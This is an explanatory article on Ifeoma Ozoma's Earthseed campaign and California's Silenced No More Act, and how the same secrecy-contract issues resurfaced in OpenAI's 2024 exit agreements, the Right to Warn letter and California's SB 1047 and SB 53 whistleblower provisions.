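# Earthseed's legacy in AI whistleblower debates and law

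## Earthseed's campaign against workplace secrecy, 2020 to 2023

Ifeoma Ozoma founded the consulting firm Earthseed after she left the social media company Pinterest in 2020 and broke a secrecy agreement by talking about racial discrimination there. The firm co-sponsored California's Silenced No More Act (SB 331), a 2021 law that voids contract terms hiding unlawful acts in the workplace. It then joined a group of investors who pressed large technology companies to follow the same rule outside California. Ozoma also created the Tech Worker Handbook, a free guide for workers deciding whether to speak out.

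The campaign was about discrimination and hardly involved AI. But the same kinds of contract were at issue again in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, and California later included whistleblower rules for AI developers in SB 53. Any law in this area has to settle five things: what a worker may disclose, to whom, which workers are covered, what happens to a contract that forbids the disclosure, and what the worker can recover if the employer retaliates. SB 331 gives workers broad protection on some of these points but doesn't address others.

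### Secrecy contracts and retaliation

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, such as a chip design or the facts of a harassment complaint. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even criticism based on public facts. *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became SB 331, explains that truth is a defense to a defamation claim but not to a claim that someone broke a non-disparagement clause. Its sample clause, from a large corporation's employment contract, covers any statement, "truthful or otherwise," that may hurt the company's reputation.

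Contracts like these often impose financial penalties for speaking. The gymnast McKayla Maroney reportedly faced a $100,000 penalty if she talked about her abuse by her team's doctor. Courts would probably refuse to enforce the most extreme penalties, but the committee's staff thought even a legally weak clause could deter victims and witnesses from coming forward.

Retaliation means firing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for a disclosure. It needs its own rules because a legislature can void a secrecy contract and still leave the employer free to fire the worker who talks.

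California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, deals mostly with retaliation. In the version that FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives as current to January 2025, it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information shows a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee has to take that information to someone on a short list:

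- a government or law enforcement agency
- a person with authority over the employee
- another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry

The section also covers people whom the employer suspects of reporting, and people who refuse to take part in a violation. Employers may not adopt policies that block such reports. An employer that retaliates owes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can order it to pay the worker's legal fees. The list of people and bodies who can receive protected reports does not include journalists or the general public. The section does not protect employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, or those who report a danger that breaks no law.

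### Ozoma at Pinterest

Ozoma worked on public policy at Pinterest. She resigned in May 2020 after a long dispute over her pay and the company's response when a colleague helped spread her personal details on extremist websites. She filed a complaint with California's civil rights agency and reached a settlement. By her account, which the state Senate Judiciary Committee retold, Pinterest could sue her under her NDA for discussing harassment or discrimination at the company, and the consequences would have bankrupted her. In June 2020 Pinterest publicly declared support for Black Lives Matter. Ozoma thought this hypocritical and spoke out despite the NDA, along with a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks.

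Ozoma's case exposed a gap in SB 820, California's 2018 law on secrecy in settlements, which did not cover race discrimination. Passed after the #MeToo movement, the law banned secrecy about the facts in settlements of sexual harassment and sex discrimination claims, once the worker had filed the claim in court or with an agency. Ozoma alleged both race and sex discrimination, and the committee's staff reasoned that she would probably not have risked bankruptcy if her claims had concerned sex alone.

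A second law from 2018, SB 1300, barred employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts as a condition of getting or keeping a job. It did not cover severance agreements, because people sign those when the job ends.

### What the Silenced No More Act does

State senator Connie Leyva wrote SB 331 to close both gaps. Earthseed sponsored it with the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it. Nearly forty organizations backed the bill, including one AI research group, the AI Now Institute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 7, 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2022. A few other states already restricted NDAs in sexual harassment cases, but Leyva's office told Insurance Journal (2021) that California would be the first to ban severance packages from including NDAs about unlawful practices.

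The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), amends two statutes. One amendment extends the 2018 rule on settlements to every form of workplace harassment and discrimination that state law prohibits. Once a worker has filed a claim in court or with an agency, a settlement cannot restrict disclosure of the facts behind the claim. The worker may ask to keep their identity secret, and the parties may keep the settlement amount confidential.

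The other amendment matters more for what came later. It covers agreements that an employer requires in exchange for a job, a raise or a bonus, and any agreement about an employee's departure. These agreements may not bar the employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and any term that does is unenforceable. If an agreement restricts what a worker can disclose about workplace conditions, it must say, in these words or equivalent ones, that "nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing information" about unlawful acts at work, such as harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful."

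An employer who offers a separation agreement must also tell the worker of their right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. Workers can sign sooner if they do so knowingly and voluntarily. The employer may not hurry them by threatening to withdraw or change the offer, or by giving different terms to people who sign early.

The closing phrase, "any other conduct," extends the act well beyond discrimination to include wrongs such as wage theft, fraud and falsified safety records. A worker needs only reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Leyva's first draft had covered "potentially unlawful" acts. Employers objected, the committee's staff conceded that almost any conduct is potentially unlawful, and Leyva adopted the reasonable-cause standard in Labor Code 1102.5.

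She left the Labor Code's list of recipients out of SB 331, so a worker can describe unlawful conduct to a reporter or post about it online, and the employer cannot enforce a contract term to the contrary. But the act regulates contracts. It makes the forbidden terms an unlawful employment practice, for which a worker can sue, but adds no protection for someone whose boss fires them for talking to that reporter. That worker has to rely on other laws, and the Labor Code's list, in section 1102.5, does not include the press.

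Employers can still protect trade secrets, proprietary information and "confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace." The committee's staff jokingly gave a plan to rob a bank as an example of a trade secret that might not be protected.

The exception for negotiated settlements leaves a larger gap. The rules on employment and separation agreements do not apply when a worker settles a discrimination or harassment claim already filed in court, with an agency, in arbitration or through the company's own complaint process. The settlement must be voluntary, deliberate and informed, it must give the worker something of value, and the worker must have had notice and a chance to hire a lawyer. If the claim went to a court or an agency, the settlement rule still protects disclosure of the facts behind it. A worker who complained only internally has neither protection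 and can still accept a settlement that requires silence.

The rest of the act depends on the word "unlawful." The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the limit with a restaurant owner, who may make the staff promise not to disparage hamburgers that merely taste bad, but cannot stop them from revealing that the meat is spoiled, in breach of the health code. SB 331 does not protect an engineer who believes that a product is dangerous but knows of no law against releasing it, just as it does not protect an employee who complains about a bad-tasting hamburger.

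### The employers' case for secrecy

Thirteen business and trade organizations, led by the Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. Their main argument was that departing workers would lose severance pay. No law requires companies to offer it, they pointed out, and companies do so in exchange for a promise not to sue, protection for confidential information, and some protection for their reputation. By taking these away, the groups said, the bill would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements" just when people most need the money.

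Much of this no longer applied after Leyva amended the bill. The final text expressly allows a departing worker to waive legal claims, and lets employers protect trade secrets and keep the size of the payment confidential. The main dispute was over reputation. The committee's staff accepted that a company could no longer buy silence about illegal conduct, and that severance agreements might be worth somewhat less to employers as a result. They doubted that the loss was large, because few ex-employees have enough money to be worth suing, and a company that sues one for exposing illegality makes itself look worse.

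That reply is reasonable, but it rests on judgment, and neither side offered data on what would happen to severance payments. The coalition also objected that the bill might encourage companies to hold back their offers until a worker files a claim, since they can still pay for silence after that. The amendments left that incentive in place because the enacted law makes an exception for negotiated settlements.

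### Taking the rule to shareholders

Hinchliffe (2022) reported in *Microsoft is the latest company to drop NDAs* that Ozoma began to think about how to protect workers outside California while the state's bill was still moving through the legislature. She argued to companies that they would have to obey the law for their Californian staff anyway, so they might as well extend its protections to their whole workforce.

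Earthseed formed the Transparency in Employment Agreements (TEA) Coalition with the investment consultancy Whistle Stop Capital, the Minderoo Foundation and Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns. In *Pulling back the curtain on concealment clauses*, Open MIC's advocacy director, Floberg, said the coalition compared technology companies' practices and chose targets by size, number of affected workers, known problems with workplace culture and brand exposure. It wrote a separate brief for each target, then approached them and, in many cases, found shareholders willing to file a formal proposal.

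The proposals asked boards to publish a report on the risks of "concealment clauses," the campaign's name for any employment term that keeps workers silent about their experiences at work, but did not demand that companies drop them. The term included arbitration agreements, since private arbitrators rarely publish their decisions. Amazon and Apple tried and failed to get the Securities and Exchange Commission's consent to leave the proposal off their ballots. The coalition also lobbied fund managers such as Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, and the advisory firms that recommend how big investors should vote.

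Whistle Stop Capital made a financial case in *Meta Platforms Exempt Solicitation* (2022), a letter urging Meta's investors to vote yes. The firm accepted that NDAs are a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but argued that hidden harassment is a risk investors cannot see until it surfaces all at once. Pinterest was the obvious example. After workers broke their NDAs, the company paid $22.5 million to settle a former executive's gender discrimination suit, and later settled with its own shareholders by pledging $50 million for workplace reforms and releasing former employees from their NDAs. The letter was weaker where it cited studies linking diverse workforces to higher profits, because those links are correlations and have little to do with what secrecy clauses cost a company.

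Six proposals reached a ballot in 2022 and three won majorities. The table sets the votes beside what each company gave.

| Company | Vote in 2022 | What the company did | What its workers may discuss as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 50% | Put California's sentence in US separation agreements; published a report | Anything they have reason to believe is unlawful |
| IBM | 65% | Floberg lists no concession | No change |
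| Twitter | 69% | Floberg lists no concession | No change |
| Meta | 62% of independent votes | Board called its existing policies sufficient | No change |
| Alphabet | No majority | Published Google's contract terms | Facts behind claims of sexual assault, harassment, discrimination and related retaliation |
| Salesforce | Proposal withdrawn | Extended SB 331's protections to all US employees | Discrimination, harassment and other unlawful conduct |
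| Microsoft | No vote reported | Changed US settlement and separation agreements | Conduct they see as illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or wage and hour violations |
| Expensify, Twilio | No vote reported | Adopted California's sentence in employment agreements | Anything they have reason to believe is unlawful |

Counting every share, the proposal at Meta won only 18.97%, according to PRI's *Risks Associated with Use of Concealment Clauses at FACEBOOK, INC*, an entry in an investor network's database. Insiders held enough votes to defeat it however other shareholders voted. In Meta's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), the board replied that the company did not require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing unlawful workplace conduct. Whistle Stop Capital noted that the reply did not cover NDAs, and was particularly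 concerned about those that workers sign to get severance pay.

A majority vote did not guarantee change either. Clean Yield, the investment firm behind the IBM proposal, celebrated the result in *Concealment Clauses Proposal Earns 64.7% Support from IBM Shareholders* (2022). A year later, investors complained that IBM still used concealment clauses in lawsuit settlements and exit agreements, though their evidence was a statement IBM had made in 2022. Their new proposal, for an independent review of IBM's efforts against harassment and discrimination, got 33.1% of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors.

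Apple moved further, after much resistance. When the coalition first asked it to adopt California's sentence, Apple declined and pointed to its existing policy, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Tell Apple*. The company then said it was "not aware" of any concealment clauses. Investors quoted in PRI's *Board policy at APPLE INC* say that soon afterward a former employee published an Apple severance agreement that contained them.

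In December 2022, Apple published the report that shareholders had voted for, *Our Commitment to an Open and Collaborative Workplace* (2022). Outside lawyers had reviewed agreements in places that account for roughly 96% of Apple's headcount. In "limited instances" they found terms that a reasonable reader would take as restricting talk about unlawful conduct. Apple thus admitted that some such clauses existed, but it promised not to enforce them and judged its own risk to be low. It did not name the lawyers or give the number of offending terms, so outsiders can't check how limited the instances were.

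Alphabet's concession was mostly to publicize Google's contract language, which it printed in its argument against the proposal. The campaigners agreed that the language largely addressed their concerns, but in Whistle Stop Capital's *Alphabet Inc. Exempt Solicitation* (2022) they asked whether it covered contractors, who by some reports made up about half the workforce, or Alphabet's businesses outside Google. As an example, they cited a Financial Times report about DeepMind, an AI lab. It said that a woman who accused a senior researcher there of sexual assault was told she would face disciplinary action if she shared details of her claims with anyone in the company. DeepMind said it regretted giving her incorrect guidance about confidentiality. This is the only case in the campaign that directly involved an AI developer, and it concerned harassment rather than the safety of AI systems.

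The campaign's influence is clearest at Salesforce, where shareholders withdrew their proposal when the company agreed to its principles, as Open MIC's *Salesforce To Adopt ‘Silenced No More’ Protections For All U.S. Employees* announced. Its influence at Microsoft is less clear. Floberg credits the coalition's engagement, but company executives Pannoni and Coleman, in *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives*, mention only feedback the company had heard. GeekWire's *Microsoft to end non competes for all but senior execs* reports that a law against the same practice was taking effect that week in Washington, Microsoft's home state. Ozoma had helped former Google and Apple workers bring that law about, so she may deserve some credit for Microsoft's change even if the law prompted it.

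Microsoft's promise is also narrower than the headlines about dropping NDAs suggested. It lists particular kinds of illegality and has no equivalent of California's "any other conduct," so it would not cover a departing engineer who knew of, say, an export violation. Google's severance terms have the same limit. Salesforce, Apple, Expensify and Twilio adopted the broader California wording, but even that covers only conduct the worker has reason to think is unlawful.

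### The Tech Worker Handbook

Changing contracts does not tell a frightened employee whom to call. In October 2021 Ozoma launched the Tech Worker Handbook, a free website, with support from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. It has four guides, each by people who had worked with whistleblowers:

- **Legal**, by The Signals Network, on questions that arise before, during and after speaking out
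- **Media**, by Lioness, on how to deal with reporters and keep control of one's own story
- **Security**, by Matt Mitchell and Elite Strategy Global, on company-managed devices, surveillance and physical safety
- **Stories**, for which the Whistleblowing International Network helps tech workers give their own accounts

The Handbook's intended readers include warehouse workers, content moderators and custodians as well as senior engineers. In *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, Ozoma writes that it is neither a set of instructions nor a call to blow the whistle. She treats whistleblowing as a personal decision to be made after weighing the risks, and wants people who go ahead to be better prepared than she could assume most were. The Handbook covers speaking out on matters of public interest, whether or not they involve discrimination or any other lawbreaking. It is therefore the part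 of Earthseed's work that most easily applies to concerns about a lawful but dangerous product, although it cannot give anyone a legal right.

### After Earthseed

Ozoma is now director of technology policy at Kapor Center Advocacy, where her work includes legislation. The documentary *My NDA* follows her and two other people. It screened at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2026, where Ozoma joined a panel on how to film people whose contracts forbid them even to admit that they signed one.

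Ozoma seems to have stopped working mainly through Earthseed. In June 2022 Hinchliffe described it as the firm through which Ozoma consulted. In her biography in SXSW's *The Risks of Making a Film About NDAs* (2026), it is a firm she founded and ran before she joined Kapor. This evidence is thin, and it doesn't show that the firm has formally closed.

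## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

In May 2024, a year after the last of these shareholder votes, the same kinds of contract caused a dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Workers wanted to talk about the safety of the technology, and anyone who refused to sign the contracts risked losing pay they had already earned.

Two resignations drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping very advanced AI under control, left in the same week, and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for the news site Vox that former employees were saying so little because of an agreement OpenAI gave them when they left. Vox published the documents five days later.

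### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, held as units in a group of holding companies named Aestas. A quarter of each grant normally vested after a year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Vested equity is a share in a company's value that a worker has already earned, and workers at Silicon Valley startups generally expect to keep it when they leave.

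OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave departing workers 60 days to sign a general release, which is a promise not to sue over past events. If they didn't sign, their units fell to zero as of the day they left, and they had to return any money the units had paid out since. Cancelling or taking back vested equity like this is called an equity clawback. In a version of the exit letter that Vox obtained, OpenAI (2024) repeated the condition, telling the worker to sign "within 60 days in order to retain such Units."

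In practice workers had much less time, because the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days. Vox found this deadline in two cases. When one worker asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity."

The release also went well beyond a promise not to sue. The worker agreed:

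- not to make disparaging statements to anyone about OpenAI, its officers or its investors in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation
- to keep the agreement's terms secret from everyone except immediate family, a lawyer, a tax adviser and an accountant
- to keep OpenAI's proprietary information secret, including its policies, practices and "philosophies," unless the chief operating officer consented in writing
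- to give back the equity and pay OpenAI's legal fees if the company proved a breach

The non-disparagement clause bound the worker for life. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. In return, the worker kept only the vested units.

OpenAI's right to demand all this is doubtful. The Aestas agreement made the units depend on a "general release of claims," and a promise never to criticize the company is not a release of claims. But the agreement also required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company," and OpenAI could have argued that this let it add terms. Few departing workers would have wanted to test that argument with most of their savings at stake.

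OpenAI could also apply pressure by controlling who sold shares. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so workers could usually sell only in tender offers, occasional sales that the company organized. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide who could take part. When one former employee refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, the company sent new ones stating that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events." If he did not sign, he would still own his units but might never be able to sell them.

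Other clauses let the company buy out a former worker's units at fair market value whenever it chose, which would end the worker's share in any later growth. The company could also remove a member whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel that person's units. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

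### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people. He said publicly that refusing had meant giving up his equity, reportedly worth nearly $2 million.

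After Piper's report, OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. Piper's sources at the company understood this as a change of policy. If the statement was accurate, Kokotajlo had not lost his units, but he had made his decision believing he would lose them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized on May 18. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any of the company's documents and that he "did not know this was happening." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

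The documents made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon's name was on the exit letter, and Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in three places on April 10, 2023. Altman's signature does not prove he had read the clause, which is on page 51 of a dense legal text. Kwon's position is more awkward because the exit letter is short and states the equity condition in one plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

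The company then dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." The release therefore did not cover people who had obtained a similar promise from OpenAI. In a memo to former employees, the company also confirmed that their vested units were safe. CNBC saw the memo, and *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted it.

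Some of the wording was weaker than a release because it left OpenAI free to change its mind. In a discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, former employees quoted emails in which the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement." OpenAI went further on July 31, when it told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees and had written to them again that month. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described this reply in a letter that the U.S. Senate (2024) published.

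OpenAI conceded less on share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and "we don't expect that to change." This was a forecast, and the agreement still contained the clause that let OpenAI choose who could sell.

### Testing the papers against SB 331

California's Silenced No More Act had been in force for more than two years, and OpenAI's release agreement was subject to California law. An engineer who resigned and received the agreement might want to tell the public that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests on a new model.

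The seven-day deadline probably meets the five-business-day minimum in California Government Code § 12964.5 (2021). Any seven consecutive days include five weekdays, so only a public holiday would leave the engineer with too few. The release also has the worker acknowledge being advised to consult a lawyer. But the period must also be reasonable, and a court might find seven days too short for a long contract with millions of dollars at stake. The act's ban on hurrying workers may not help the engineer, because OpenAI pressed people in its emails to meet the deadline, not to sign early.

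The release omits the required sentence about unlawful acts, which is a much bigger problem for OpenAI. It lets workers disclose information about sexual harassment or abuse, unless they are the accused, and it preserves "protected rights" that a contract cannot waive. A worker would not learn from either passage that they could talk about race discrimination or fraud. OpenAI could argue that the general reference to protected rights was enough, but the legislature wrote the sentence so that workers would not have to work out those rights for themselves.

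Even with the sentence in place, SB 331 would not protect the engineer's criticism of the rushed tests if the tests broke no law. A commenter on the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* similarly wrote that general criticism of OpenAI's research as unsafe would not qualify unless the speaker believed the research amounted to something like criminal endangerment.

The missing sentence might help the engineer indirectly. If a court struck out the whole non-disparagement clause because it lacked the sentence, the engineer could call OpenAI reckless without having to show that it had done anything illegal. A narrower ruling would lift the clause only for statements about unlawful acts. Either way, OpenAI could still try to keep the test results secret under the act's exception for confidential information.

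No court has ruled on whether seven days was reasonable, whether OpenAI's exceptions were close enough to the required sentence, or how much of a clause is unenforceable without that sentence. Nor has any court decided whether OpenAI could lawfully have canceled vested equity over a refusal to sign, which SB 331 does not address. The release sent most disputes to private arbitration, so a public ruling was unlikely.

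### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

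The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. They said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated." California's general whistleblower statute and SB 331 both have this gap.

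They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Support open criticism, and let workers raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
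4. Do not retaliate against workers who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle would require the most of companies. The signatories accepted that workers should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed. Workers would have little protection if the company decided, but if workers decided for themselves, a company could find it hard to object to almost any leak. The principles were also requests for voluntary promises, so workers gained no legal remedy from them if a company refused to make those promises.

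The first principle resembles Ozoma's campaign against concealment clauses, but the letter does not mention her, Earthseed or SB 331. William Saunders, who signed the letter, traced its four principles to events at OpenAI. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024) reports that he cited the company's NDAs and the firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner.

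Critics complained that the signatories had revealed very little. The newsletter Platformer titled its article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Sherwood News found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim.

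Sherwood News also suggested that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. This reply is only partly convincing. OpenAI had by then promised to release most former staff from the ban on criticism, so they were freer to give opinions. But they still had to protect confidential information, which would often have included detailed evidence. The one specific complaint was also better founded than it first appeared. Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, and that the company later reversed its denial of this.

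### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Their lawyers then wrote to the agency's chair on July 1, 2024. The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that OpenAI's agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law behind the rule.

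The lawyers made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements. The table compares them with the exit release that Vox published.

| Allegation | Terms of the 2024 exit release |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC | No express exception in the clause, but another paragraph let workers give information to "any state or federal agency" |
| Workers needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | The chief operating officer had to consent to any disclosure of proprietary information, though the same paragraph on agencies applied |
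| Workers had to keep secret the agreements that themselves broke securities law | Terms secret from all but family and professional advisers, with exceptions for legal duties and protected rights |
| Workers had to give up money that Congress meant as a reward for whistleblowers | Workers waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf |

Based on this text, the first two allegations look weaker than the lawyers suggested, because the release expressly allowed workers to give information to agencies. But the complaint also covered other agreements, whose terms may have been stricter. The allegation about rewards is stronger. According to Legal Dive, the SEC had recently fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over exit agreements that stopped workers from collecting whistleblower money. OpenAI might reply that another part of its release limited the waiver to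 money "from OpenAI," whereas the SEC pays its own awards.

Legal Dive notes that the SEC treats an agreement that discourages people from contacting regulators as a violation in itself. The whistleblowers therefore did not have to show that OpenAI had punished anyone. The SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million over confidentiality terms that made no exception for SEC whistleblowers. But the rule only protects reports of securities violations, so an engineer worried about a dangerous model would have to connect the danger to something like a false statement to investors. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would stop AI companies from using contracts to take away workers' rights to report safety dangers.

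The SEC would not tell Business Insider whether it had received a complaint. Members of Congress questioned OpenAI themselves. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024), a senior Republican senator, asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answer would show whether the consent clause had affected anyone.

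Warren and Trahan, both Democrats, wrote a week later, on August 8, to ask which document would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook permitted something that a worker's contract prohibited. The question matters because people who have left can still fear an older contract even when the handbook reassures current staff.

### Company policies since 2024

In its July 31 reply to the senators, OpenAI said it had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024 for concerns about AI safety and breaches of law or policy. It also said its handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. These measures met part of the Right to Warn letter's second principle. Unlike SB 331, the hotline covered dangers that broke no law, but it was the company's own channel, and the signatories had wanted one that also reached regulators and an independent organization. Warren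 and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it.

Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

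A coalition of whistleblowing and AI organizations later called on the companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI Companies* argues that employees are often the first people, and perhaps the only ones, in a position to notice a dangerous development. Publication would let outsiders check whether a policy covers risks that don't involve breaking the law, who receives the reports and whether former staff can use it. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that of seven companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

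### Why shareholders had no vote

Earthseed's shareholder campaign would not have worked at OpenAI, because investors could not buy its shares on a stock exchange and file a proposal. The Aestas agreement required members to get the company's consent before transferring their units, and it voided any transfer that would have pushed the company past 2,000 holders of record or forced it to report to the SEC. Workers who left had the best reason to oppose the exit agreements, but they kept only an economic interest and lost any right to vote or to inspect the company's books.

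Google DeepMind is different because it belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. Alphabet's investors can file shareholder proposals, although the one on concealment clauses failed in 2022.

Anthropic's 2026 filing for a public share offering could open the same route. The filing gives outsiders no vote, but once the shares trade, investors who meet the SEC's ownership rules could put a request for a report on secrecy clauses to a vote, as Apple investors did. The vote would be advisory. If Anthropic's insiders keep most of the voting power, they could also defeat the request, as Meta's insiders did.

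## California's AI whistleblower provisions, from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in February 2024, before the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements began. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test whether their systems could help someone attack public infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and it would have protected employees who reported such dangers. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which gives some AI workers the right to warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger even if their employer has broken no law.

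### SB 1047 and the OpenAI dispute

Under SB 1047, developers and their contractors could not stop employees from giving information to the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did, according to *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, a summary by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. They also could not use employment contracts to block these reports. Employees could report a developer's failure to comply with the bill. They could also report a model capable of causing "critical harm," the bill's term for disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, without identifying a violation of law.

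The OpenAI dispute directly shaped the bill's whistleblower protections. In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee recommended strengthening them, shortly after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter appeared. In *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, an August article in The Markup, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she helped add the protections because people in the industry felt muzzled by punitive NDAs. The changes addressed the letter's complaint that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity.

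Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, supported the bill partly for its whistleblower section. He believed the bill would have prevented Microsoft's unapproved test of an OpenAI model in India in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. This is plausible because the bill required developers to adopt safety protocols and let employees report violations. But Microsoft ran the test, so an OpenAI employee might not have been able to accuse OpenAI of breaking the rules.

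Technology companies fought SB 1047 hard but said little about whistleblowers, even in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to legislators. Opponents concentrated on the testing requirements and the possible harm to startups and open-source software. Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

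After the veto, Newsom asked academics and policy experts to recommend a different approach. They pointed out in their June 2025 report that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of whistleblower reports, perhaps including good-faith warnings about risk. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

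### Earthseed's documented connections

The Markup's article names Ozoma as one of the people who defended tech whistleblowers before the Right to Warn signatories did. It treats the Silenced No More Act as a forerunner of their campaign, though it misdates the act and misspells her first name. It does not report that anyone working on SB 1047 consulted her or used her law as a model.

Ozoma's connections to SB 53 are through organizations that had worked with her. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists more than fifty supporters, including The Signals Network, which wrote the legal guide in Ozoma's Tech Worker Handbook. The list does not include Ozoma, Earthseed, the Kapor Center or the two groups that sponsored SB 331 with Earthseed. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California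 Action.

Omidyar Network, which helped fund the Handbook, also backed SB 53. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the network's chief executive praised the bill for protecting the public and giving companies clarity, but did not mention whistleblowers.

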